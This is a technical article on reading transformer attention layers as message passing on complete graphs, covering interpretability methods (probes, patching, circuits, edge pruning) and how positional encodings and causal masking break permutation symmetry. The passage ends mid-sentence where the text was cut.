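# Reading Transformers as Message Passing on Complete Graphs: Which Interpretability Lessons from Graph Networks Carry Over to Language Models

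## Graph networks, transformers and what it means to read them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data that form a graph, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind large language models, and it usually takes text as input. Largely separate research communities developed the two, but both keep a list of vectors, one per atom or piece of text, and revise each vector by mixing in others. In a transformer, this step is called attention, and it can be written as a GNN operation on a graph that connects every piece of text to every other.

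GNN researchers know a good deal about how information gets lost or blurred when vectors mix, and this might help people trying to work out what happens inside a language model. Some of that knowledge should apply to transformers, but some probably won't, because language models have features that ordinary GNNs lack. Working out which lessons apply takes some vocabulary from both fields.

### Graphs and the GNN update

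A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) also shows the characters of *Othello* as a graph, with edges for their interactions. If an edge is directed, information flows along it one way only. A node's neighbours are the nodes that share an edge with it.

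A GNN keeps one vector per node, the node state. At the start this vector holds whatever the data give for the node (for an atom, its element). A layer is one round of revision: it takes in all the node states, puts out new ones and leaves the edges alone. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the state of node $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $\mathcal{N}(i)$ for the neighbours of $i$. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, splits a layer into three steps, message, aggregate and update, which together make up message passing:

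$$m_{ij}^{\ell} = \psi(h_i^{\ell}, h_j^{\ell}) \quad \text{for each } j \in \mathcal{N}(i)$$

$$m_i^{\ell} = \bigoplus_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} m_{ij}^{\ell}$$

$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \phi(h_i^{\ell}, m_i^{\ell})$$

Here $\psi$ and $\phi$ are learned functions, usually small neural networks, and $\bigoplus$ is the aggregation, which is a sum, a mean, a maximum or some other operation whose result does not depend on the order of the messages. After one layer, a node's state reflects its neighbours, and after two layers it also reflects their neighbours, so $k$ layers carry information at most $k$ steps.

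The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a source node, has exactly this form. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a GNN that learned it. Each message is the sender's current distance plus the length of the edge, and the aggregation is the minimum. Take three nodes S, A and B, with edges of length 2 between S and A, 3 between A and B, and 7 between S and B. The source S starts at 0, while A and B start at 1,000, a stand-in for "not reached yet". Each node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0. In the first layer, B receives 7 from S, 1,003 from A and 1,000 from itself, so its new state is 7. The state of A becomes 2. In the second layer, B receives 7 from S, 5 from A and 7 from itself, so it ends at 5, the correct shortest distance.

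### Tokens and the attention update

A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token gets a vector, and the layers revise these vectors just as a GNN revises its node states, so the same symbol, $h_i^{\ell}$, now denotes the token state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$.

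The part of a layer that moves information between tokens is the attention head. It has three learned matrices, which turn each token state into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i^{\ell}, \qquad k_j = W_K h_j^{\ell}, \qquad v_j = W_V h_j^{\ell}$$

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j'} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j$$

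The dot product of a query and a key gives a score for the pair. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vector, keeps the scores from growing with that length. The exponentials then turn the scores into attention weights $w_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 for each token $i$. If the scaled scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are the single numbers 10, 4 and −2, the head outputs about 7.5, most of it from the token with the highest score.

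A layer runs several heads at once, each with its own matrices, and a further learned matrix merges their outputs into one vector $\tilde h_i^{\ell}$. Three more parts complete the layer. The residual connection adds the layer's input to its output, so that a token keeps its earlier state. Layer normalisation rescales the entries of a vector to a standard mean and spread, followed by a learned adjustment. The token-wise MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token state separately: it expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the vector back. Joshi puts these together as

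$$h_i^{\ell+1} = \text{MLP}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(h_i^{\ell} + \tilde h_i^{\ell})\big).$$

This is a compressed version. Most current language models normalise before attention and again before the MLP, and they have a second residual connection around the MLP:

$$a_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell} + \tilde h_i^{\ell}, \qquad h_i^{\ell+1} = a_i^{\ell} + \text{MLP}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(a_i^{\ell})\big),$$

where the heads work from normalised states. The difference matters for interpretation. In the second form a token state is a running sum to which every head and every MLP adds something, and interpretability researchers call this sum the residual stream. In both forms only the heads carry anything from one token to another. So if the state of one token contains information about another token, that information came through attention.

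### Where the comparison comes from

Chaitanya Joshi popularised the comparison in a 2020 essay for The Gradient, *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, which describes sentences as fully connected graphs of words. Joshi credits earlier work, including a talk by Arthur Szlam on the shared history of attention and GNNs and a DeepMind position paper on "graph networks". Joshi also lists techniques that transformers depend on and GNNs seldom use, including positional encodings (information about token order) and causal masking. Joshi doubted that attention over a full graph would reveal which links between words matter, writing "I'm not so convinced by this view yet."

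In *Everything is Connected*, Veličković (2023) approached the correspondence from the GNN side, asking what a GNN should do when the edges aren't given. The options are to assume no edges, assume all possible edges, or try to infer them. Assuming all of them and weighting the messages by attention gives essentially a transformer. Joshi's 2025 paper, which has the same title as the essay, sets out the correspondence equation by equation.

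In March 2026, Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues argued in *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing* that the two kinds of network share failures as well as formulas, and that deep transformers run into many of the difficulties already familiar from GNNs. This is a much stronger claim than saying the formulas match, because two networks with nearly the same update rule can still behave differently after training.

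### Probes, patching and circuits

Reading a network, as meant here, is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms people can understand. For a network built out of node states, this means asking which information is in which state, how it got there, and what algorithm the layers carry out. In the shortest-path example, the state of B holds 7 after one layer and 5 after two, the 5 came by way of A, and the algorithm is Bellman–Ford. In a trained network, nobody knows the answers in advance, and researchers have to find them indirectly.

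A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from node states. Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, trained GNNs to distinguish graphs that contain either a three-by-three grid or a small house shape from graphs that contain both. The grid has four squares and the house has one, so a count of five squares identifies the graphs with both. Of the properties tested, linear probes fitted to the layers of the trained networks consistently recovered the number of squares best. This result is consistent with the networks counting squares, but it doesn't establish that they do. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, warns that a successful probe shows a correlation between a state and a property, but not whether the network uses that property. Probes can also do fairly well on networks with random weights, so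 a high score means little without a baseline.

Patching tests whether a model uses an internal value by replacing it with the value from another input and checking what changes. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one that begins "The Colosseum is in the city of". Without patching, the model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome". Copying the state at the token "Tower" after layer 20 into the same layer of the Colosseum run changes the answer to "Paris", so the copied state was sufficient, in that context, to switch the city.

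The direction of a patch matters because the two directions test different things and often give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish copying values from a working run into a corrupted one, which tests whether those values are enough to restore a behaviour, from copying corrupted values into a working run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the original values.

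A circuit is a small part of a network that is both sufficient and necessary for a given behaviour, though some researchers require only sufficiency and others want the smallest such part. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture by raising the score of "Prize". Corrupting either word's vector, the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so all four are necessary. But if a researcher starts from random words and restores one part at a time, only the neuron brings "Prize" back. Restoring the head's output alone does nothing because the vector for "Peace" is still wrong, so this test would miss most of the circuit if used on its own.

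Real circuits can be about as tidy as this one, at least in small GNNs. In a shortest-path network, He and colleagues recovered a 10-parameter circuit from a computation graph with 18,240 edges. The circuit matched the minimal one that theory predicts for Bellman–Ford.

The word "graph" can mean two things here. In the token graph, the nodes are the tokens of an input and the edges are the pairs between which attention may pass information. Circuits belong to a different graph, which Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, call the component-level graph. Its nodes are heads and MLPs, and its edges are the possible routes between them through the residual stream. A head is a single node in the component graph, yet it operates at every token of the token graph. The same complication arises in GNNs, where, as He and colleagues point out, a single neuron has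 a separate activation at every node of the input. They average its scores over the nodes to get one number per connection.

### What makes GNNs hard to read, and where transformers may differ

GNN research has identified three difficulties that bear on all this.

Nodes in a GNN have no fixed identity. The network is permutation equivariant, meaning that shuffling its inputs only shuffles its outputs in the same way. Two nodes with equal states and matching surroundings therefore remain indistinguishable after any number of layers.

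Aggregation merges the messages from a node's neighbours, so different sets of messages can give the same result. For example, 1 and 5 have the same sum and mean as 3 and 3, and neither the sum nor the mean shows what each neighbour contributed. Taking the maximum distinguishes these two sets but doesn't distinguish some others, and Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues note that no single aggregation method always works.

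Node states become more similar with depth. This is called oversmoothing in GNNs and rank collapse in transformers, and "state convergence" here refers to both. When Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used GNNs to predict the smell of molecules, they got their best results with two layers rather than three or four. They mention the dilution of node states as a known risk of adding more layers.

It would be convenient if each of these carried straight over to language models. There are two places where the comparison may fail.

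One is the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Language models that generate text one token at a time need it because otherwise they could look up the next token during training. In the attention formula, the mask adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which makes its weight exactly zero. With four tokens, a complete graph has 16 directed connections, counting each token's connection to itself. The mask leaves 10, so the graph is no longer complete. Its nodes are also no longer interchangeable, because the first token receives nothing from the others while the last receives information from all of them.

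The other is scale. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues found GNNs with about 3,000 parameters that did well on their task, whereas Llama-3.1-70B has 70 billion. Size makes every search slower and also leaves researchers without a known correct answer to check their results against. Such an answer was available to He and colleagues, who could check their circuit against a theoretical prediction. Tan and colleagues test their methods on semi-synthetic transformers, whose circuits are known by construction, because they know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

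## Writing an attention layer as message passing

We can write an attention layer as a GNN layer by treating every token as a neighbour of every token, including itself, and sorting the layer's operations into messages, aggregation and update. The attention layer fits this form closely but not perfectly.

### Matching the steps

Start with a single head, and leave aside for now the matrix that merges several heads. Joshi takes the message from token $j$ to token $i$ to be the value vector of $j$ multiplied by its attention weight. The aggregation is a sum over all tokens:

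$$m_{ij} = w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad m_i = \sum_j m_{ij}$$

This sum is the head's output. The rest of the layer works on each token separately, so it belongs to the update $\phi(h_i^{\ell}, m_i)$. The first residual connection adds $m_i$ to the token's state, and the MLP, with its own normalisation and residual connection, then completes the update.

In this worked example of one head, a token receives messages from three tokens, A, B and C, including itself, and every vector is a single number.

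| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | ln 2 | 0 |
| Exponential of the score | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Attention weight | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Value | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Message (weight × value) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The exponentials add up to 4, and dividing each by 4 gives the weights. The aggregated message is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. If the receiving token's state was 10, the residual connection makes it 13, and the MLP then adds a term computed from that state alone.

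*X-LogSMask* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard transformer encoder layer is one step of message passing on the complete graph. The short proof sets each token's neighbourhood to the whole set of tokens and matches the terms. The theorem covers encoder layers, which have no causal mask. A causal mask removes some of the terms from the sum over tokens.

### A message that depends on everyone

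By definition, a message may depend only on the states of its sender and receiver. But in these equations, the denominator of the weight $w_{ij}$ sums the exponentiated scores of all the tokens, so the message depends on all of their states.

If the score of C rises from 0 to ln 5, the exponentials become 1, 2 and 5, which sum to 8. The weight of A falls from 1/4 to 1/8 and its message from 1 to 0.5, even though neither A nor the receiver has changed. Both Joshi and Li et al. write the message as a function of two states but then include all the other states in the denominator, so neither derivation quite fits its starting definition.

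The repair is easy. The DeepMind position paper on graph networks, *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), has each edge carry an unnormalised weight, which depends on the pair, and a value, which depends on the sender. Normalisation happens only when the messages arrive. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the scaled score, the message becomes a pair, the aggregation becomes two separate sums, and the update begins with a division:

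$$m_{ij} = \big(e^{s_{ij}} v_j,\; e^{s_{ij}}\big), \qquad (n_i, z_i) = \sum_j m_{ij}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \frac{n_i}{z_i}$$

With the original scores, the three messages are (4, 1), (0, 2) and (8, 1). Their sum is (12, 4), and 12/4 is again 3. With the higher score for C, only C's message changes, to (40, 5), so the sum is (44, 8) and the result is 44/8 = 5.5. The position paper counts the division as part of the aggregation, which gives the same results.

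*Centered Self-Attention Layers* (Ali, Galanti and Wolf, 2023) treats the exponentiated score as an edge weight, so the softmax denominator is the total weight of the edges arriving at a token, or its weighted degree. Many GNNs also normalise by degree, but their degrees usually come from the input graph and stay fixed, whereas in attention a change to any one token can alter the degree.

This makes attention harder to explain one pair at a time. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain a pair's score from the two states involved. They note that this doesn't fully explain the attention weight, since understanding why a head attended to one token may require understanding why it didn't attend to the others. Their method also gives scores for the competing tokens, but someone has to pick out the important ones by hand.

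The difficulty goes away if the weights $w_{ij}$ are taken as given, because the contribution of token $j$ then depends only on the state of $j$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, observe that the choice of which tokens a head reads from is separate from what it reads and writes. An analyst can therefore safely treat messages as pairwise when studying what information a head moves, but not when studying why it moves that information from a particular token.

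### Many graphs, and heads as edge types

An ordinary GNN uses the same graph in every layer, such as the bonds of a molecule, but attention has no fixed graph. Arroyo and colleagues describe the attention matrix as a learned adjacency matrix (a table of which nodes are connected, and how strongly). Training fixes the query and key matrices, but the model computes new attention weights for each input, layer and head. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) calls this a soft topology. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so one prompt produces 1,024 weighted graphs over the same tokens. A claim about a model's "attention graph" therefore means little unless the writer specifies the input, layer and head, or explains how the graphs were combined.

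Within a layer, the heads act like different types of edge. GNNs for molecules can use one message function for single bonds and another for double bonds, and the DeepMind position paper suggests reading multi-head attention in the same way. The usual description of a layer obscures this, because it joins the head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that it is equivalent to give each head $k$ its own block of that matrix, $W_O^k$, and add up the results:

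$$\tilde h_i = \sum_k \sum_j w_{ij}^k\, W_O^k W_V^k\, h_j$$

For models that normalise first, $h_j$ here is the normalised state. Each pair of tokens now has one edge per head. Each edge type has its own attention weights, which scale the message, and its own matrix $W_O^k W_V^k$, which determines the message's content.

Some heads look like recognisable edge types. Arroyo and colleagues show four attention patterns from the language model Gemma 7B on a short greeting that begins "Hello! I've been well". Each token attends to itself in one head, to the marker that opens the text in another, and to the token just before it in a third. The fourth pattern comes from an apostrophe head.

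I wouldn't treat a head's type like a bond's type in chemistry, which the data specify. Researchers infer a head's type from examples, and it may not hold for others. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role in the prompt under study and generally don't expect them to play only that role.

Heads can also compensate for one another. In one experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads to change a prediction. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending. If so, an analyst who removes one type of edge and sees no change can't conclude that those edges carried no information.

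### The part that passes no messages

Most of a transformer's parameters are outside the message passing. If token states have length $d$, the query, key, value and output matrices together hold about $4d^2$ parameters. The MLP, with its fourfold expansion, holds about $8d^2$, or two thirds of the layer's parameters.

The share can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which replace the single MLP with a pool of smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) gives pool sizes of 128 for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi-K2.

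In GNN terms, all of this happens inside the update function $\phi$, so a drawing of the token graph leaves it out. Such a drawing might show that information from "Colosseum" reached the last token of a prompt, but not how an MLP helped turn that information into "Rome". Elhage and colleagues mostly studied transformers without MLPs, partly because they had been much less successful at understanding MLP layers.

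Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, measured how much each part of a model adds to the token states and found that MLPs generally scored higher than attention heads. The comparison somewhat favors MLPs, because they split each attention layer into heads but left each MLP whole. Still, an account of a language model that covers only the messages between tokens leaves out a lot.

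### What a complete graph leaves to the analyst

In an ordinary GNN, the input graph limits which nodes can influence each other, whatever the weights are. Two atoms five bonds apart can't affect each other in a three-layer network. If a node's state reflects a distant node, the information must have come along the paths between them, and there may be only a few.

A complete graph gives no such help. Every token can reach every other in one layer, and all inputs of the same length have the same graph, whether they are poems or computer programs. Li and colleagues state as a lemma that attention places no structural limit on which tokens can send messages to which others. The position paper also warns that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes.

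So all the structure has to come from the learned weights, which never fully remove a permitted edge because, as Lee notes, the softmax never returns exactly zero. The learned pattern also may not match one that people would have drawn. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) let transformers attend freely over data that came with a graph, and the learned connections tended not to correlate with that graph.

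Even a small model can be hard to read this way. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer with one head per layer to add two-digit numbers. The model got the sum right, but it spread information about each token across all the positions, and its attention patterns showed no obvious algorithm.

### Choosing which graph to draw

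Before interpreting the graph, an analyst has to decide whether to draw every permitted edge, draw only the edges whose attention weight exceeds a threshold, or weight edges by their measured effect.

Drawing every permitted edge is safe because no information can have taken a route that is missing from the graph. The full graph is also enough for arguments about what a layer could do. But with a causal mask, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 edges per head, and the graph doesn't show which ones matter.

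Dropping attention weights below a threshold leaves few enough for a person to inspect. *HalluZig* (2026), a method for detecting false statements made by language models, averages the heads in each layer and keeps only the top percentiles of the weights. The averaging can hide a specialised head. If one head out of 32 gives a token a weight of 0.9 and the others each give it 0.01, the average is below 0.04.

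A fixed threshold also treats early and late tokens differently, because each token's attention weights add up to 1 however many tokens it can attend to. A weight of 0.05 is half the average for the tenth token in a text and fifty times the average for the thousandth. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying each weight by the number of tokens available. In the models tested, a cut-off between 1.5 and 2.5 on this product separated unusually concentrated attention from the near-uniform bulk, so an edge counts if its weight is about twice the average. The exact cut-off is a judgement call, and lower ones give larger graphs.

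The bigger problem is that an attention weight isn't the size of a message. In the worked example, B has the largest weight and contributes nothing, because its value is 0. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure contribution by how far a message points along the total output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (w_{ij} v_j)}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

(In a full layer, $v_j$ here includes the output matrix.) For A, B and C, this gives contributions of 1/3, 0 and 2/3. A threshold of 0.3 on the weights keeps only the edge from B, while the same threshold on the contributions keeps only those from A and C. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contributions, or 44.9% with the first token left out. Also using the direction of the value vectors raised the 44.9% to 83.4%.

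The first token makes such a difference because it is often an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention although its content doesn't warrant it. Its value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than is typical for the same head, according to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026). The edges from this token still affect the model's predictions, which got steadily worse when Cunningham and Cirone shrank its value vector towards zero. They found that this vector points slightly against the other tokens' value vectors, and they argue that it cancels the drift that would otherwise build up from many small messages.

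Any pruned graph needs to be tested by setting the messages on the removed edges to zero and running the model again to see whether its predictions stay the same. They may well change, since Draye and colleagues report that keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring edges for each token breaks a trained model's performance.

Their alternative is to retrain the model so that it needs fewer edges. They add a gate to each edge that is either open or shut, and penalise open gates for as long as the model's prediction error stays near its original level. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its edges and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 0.44%, with only slightly higher error. These graphs are far easier to read, and the missing edges carry no information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for this extra training as the method's main limitation. The graph also may not describe the original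 model, since retraining may change how the model works.

Weighting edges by measured effect avoids confusing attention with influence, and it seems the best of the three for most questions about a particular prediction. Ferrando and Voita start from the final state at one token and work backwards, keeping an edge if what it adds is close enough to the resulting sum. For the worked example, their measure also gives 1/3, 0 and 2/3. The two measures differ when messages oppose each other. For example, messages of 4 and −1 add up to 3. Cunningham and Cirone's measure gives 4/3 and −1/3, but Ferrando and Voita's sets negative values to zero and drops the second edge, although removing it would change the sum from 3 to 4. This could remove an attention sink that works by cancellation from the graph.

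The effects measured by patching, and therefore which edges appear to matter, depend on the comparison prompt. Ferrando and Voita give the example of a model completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the answer must be later than 32. An earlier study used a comparison prompt with the year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads mattered for this prompt and the original, presumably because the model still has to compare numbers to rule out 00. When the year ended in 00 instead, the heads that do the comparing mattered less, so they stood out as specific to the original task.

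Effect graphs can also leave out the reason for an edge. Many of them, including Ferrando and Voita's, treat attention weights as constants. Kamath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their earlier graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer. The edge was correct but explained little, because it didn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. When they broke down the attention scores, they found heads that respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle information that those heads could match at "Sally", the model guessed generic aunt names instead.

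## Telling tokens apart: order, position and symmetry

The attention formula doesn't include a token's position, so attention alone can't distinguish a sentence from the same words rearranged. GNNs have the same symmetry, which suits molecules because the numbering of their atoms is arbitrary. Word order affects meaning, so a language model needs something to break the symmetry. Positional encodings and the causal mask both do this.

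### Why plain attention ignores order

Take a layer with no causal mask and no positional encoding. Let $\sigma$ be a permutation of the positions, and feed the layer the rearranged states $h'_i = h_{\sigma(i)}$. Each score depends only on two states, so $s'_{ij} = s_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}$. The softmax denominator adds up the same exponentials in a different order, so $w'_{ij} = w_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}$. The head's output at position $i$ is therefore

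$$\text{head}'_i = \sum_j w_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)}\, v_{\sigma(j)} = \sum_k w_{\sigma(i)k}\, v_k = \text{head}_{\sigma(i)},$$

which is the old output, moved to the new place. The residual connection, the normalisation and the MLP work on each token separately, so they preserve this relation. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so it holds at any depth. This is permutation equivariance.

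Exchanging the first and third positions, $\sigma$ turns "dog bites man" into "man bites dog". Suppose the exponentiated scores of "dog" with "dog", "bites" and "man" are 1, 1 and 2, and the values of these words are 4, 0 and 8. The head's output at "dog" is then (4 + 0 + 16)/4 = 5 in both sentences. The outputs at the other two words also match across the sentences, as do the outputs of every later layer, so the final states contain no information about who bit whom.

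GNNs face a version of this problem even when the graph has plenty of structure. In Joshi's formulation, a permutation of the nodes rearranges the node states together with the rows and columns of the adjacency matrix. Some permutations leave both unchanged, such as rotating a benzene ring by one carbon atom. Equivariance then forces the atoms that change places to have equal states, so all six carbons have the same state after every layer, whatever the weights.

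Message passing can also fail to distinguish nodes that no symmetry connects. For example, an atom in a ring of six identical atoms always has the same state as an atom in either of two separate rings of three, because every atom starts in the same state and receives two identical messages in each round.

A complete graph is the extreme case, because every permutation of its nodes leaves its adjacency matrix unchanged. Only content can then distinguish the tokens. In "the dog bites the man", the two occurrences of "the" would have identical states at every layer.

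### Absolute and rotary encodings

An absolute encoding adds a vector $p_i$ for position $i$ to the token's initial vector $e_i$. The word "dog" in first place and "dog" in third place then start out different, and the symmetry is gone before the first layer. The original transformer computed these vectors from sines and cosines, while GPT-3 learned one for each position. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, expand the resulting first-layer score into four terms:

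$$q_i \cdot k_j = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j, \qquad M = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

If the last term dominates, the head attends by position whatever the words are. If the first dominates, it attends by content.

A rotary encoding, which Llama and many other language models use, leaves the token states alone. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that their dot product depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. In two dimensions, with an angle of $\theta$ per position and $R$ for a rotation,

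$$q_i \cdot k_j \;\rightarrow\; q_i^\top R_{(j-i)\theta}\, k_j.$$

If the unrotated query and key are both (1, 0) and $\theta$ is 30 degrees, the score is 1 at distance zero, 0.87 at distance one, 0.5 at distance two and 0 at distance three. Longer vectors consist of many such pairs of entries, each with its own angle. The rotation isn't applied to the value vectors, so it changes the weight a message receives but not its content.

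Other relative encodings add a term to the score. T5's relative bias adds a learned number for each range of distances, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows linearly with distance.

### The causal mask as a source of order

Transformers need positional encodings to register word order only if they lack a causal mask, and most language models have one. With the mask, the sum for token $i$ covers only tokens up to $i$, so rearranging the text changes which terms are in the sum. In the example above, "dog" receives only its own message when it comes first, giving an output of 4, and all three messages when it comes last, giving an output of 5.

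*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes the masked token graph as directed. Making the graph directed has other effects besides giving the tokens an order. The network is still equivariant if the permutation also rearranges the mask, but only the identity permutation leaves the mask unchanged.

One masked layer isn't enough, though. A language model predicts the next token from the last token's state, which after one layer doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens. The last token has the same query and receives the same messages in any order. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains why a second layer changes this by comparing the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). Let a = 6, b = 0 and c = 3, and let each layer replace a state with the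 mean of all states up to that position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c), input | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| after one layer | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| after two layers | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| (b, a, c), input | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| after one layer | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| after two layers | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

After one layer, the last state is 3 in both sequences, but the first state is 6 in one and 0 in the other. The second layer passes that difference to the last token. Irie, like many writers, calls unmasked attention permutation invariant. Strictly, the list of outputs is equivariant, and only a quantity pooled over all the tokens, such as their mean, is invariant.

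The mask can even provide exact positions. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove this with a head that gives every token the same key, so that the token at position $t$ attends equally to all $t$ tokens up to and including itself. The first token has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0. The output at position $t$ is then

$$\text{head}_t = \frac{1}{t}\cdot 1 + \sum_{j=2}^{t} \frac{1}{t}\cdot 0 = \frac{1}{t}.$$

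An MLP can turn $1/t$ into $t$, and later heads can use $t$ to compute distances. If the token at position $t$ has the query $(1, -t)$ and the token at position $j$ has the key $(j, 1)$, their dot product is $j - t$. For the fifth token attending to the third, this is −2.

The construction depends on the first token being recognisable, which a special start-of-text token usually ensures. If all the tokens are the same, every weighted mean of their values is the same too, so the mask and a rotary encoding make no difference, since both affect only the weights.

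The signal also weakens as the sequence gets longer. $1/t$ changes by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only about 0.000001 between positions 1,000 and 1,001. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that separating neighbouring positions this way needs parameters that grow rapidly with $t$, so the mask is a weaker source of positional information than absolute encodings.

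A single attention head is also weaker without positional encodings. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that such a head can't learn to always attend to the previous token. The counterexample is a sequence with repeated tokens, which have equal keys and therefore equal scores. A head with rotary encodings can learn the pattern. The proof covers only a head in isolation, and several layers together may still learn it without encodings.

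### Models trained without encodings

Trained models do pick up position from the causal mask. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained causal language models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without positional encodings. They did the same with models that have no causal mask and instead fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. The two columns come from different tasks, so perplexities are comparable only within a column.

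| Encoding | With causal mask | Without causal mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned absolute | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Leaving out the encodings cost the causal models very little and ruined the others, which is what the symmetry argument predicts.

Haviv and colleagues then trained probes to predict each token's position from its state. In the causal model without encodings, the probes did no better than chance at the first layer, but by the middle of the network they did about as well as in the model with learned encodings. The probes were less accurate for later positions, as the $1/t$ argument suggests. To test whether the predictions depend on order, the researchers shuffled all the text before a randomly chosen token, and the average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. So the model uses order, though this test doesn't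 show that it uses the absolute positions the probes recovered.

A model without position encodings may mostly use distances between tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, generally with problem lengths up to 20 in training and up to 40 in testing. Models without position encodings generalised best overall. Their attention patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's relative bias and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encodings. This is compatible with the probing result, since a head can compute a distance from two absolute positions.

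The finding about length is less secure. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* finds absolute encodings more powerful, both in theory and in experiments. It attributes the disagreement partly to training, because Kazemnejad and colleagues' training never included the absolute encodings for later positions.

Positional encodings may matter more for training than for running the finished model. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) removes them after pretraining, then briefly retrains the model at its original context length. The model recovers its abilities and can handle longer texts than those it was trained on. Two models with nearly the same weights and abilities could therefore represent order quite differently.

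Many recent models mix layers with and without encodings. A common design alternates global attention that has no encoding with sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, explain how the global layers of such a model can still respond to distance. Tokens close together have overlapping windows, so their averages share many terms and come out alike. Under simplifying assumptions (uniform attention and unrelated values), the cosine similarity of two outputs $d$ tokens apart, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is about

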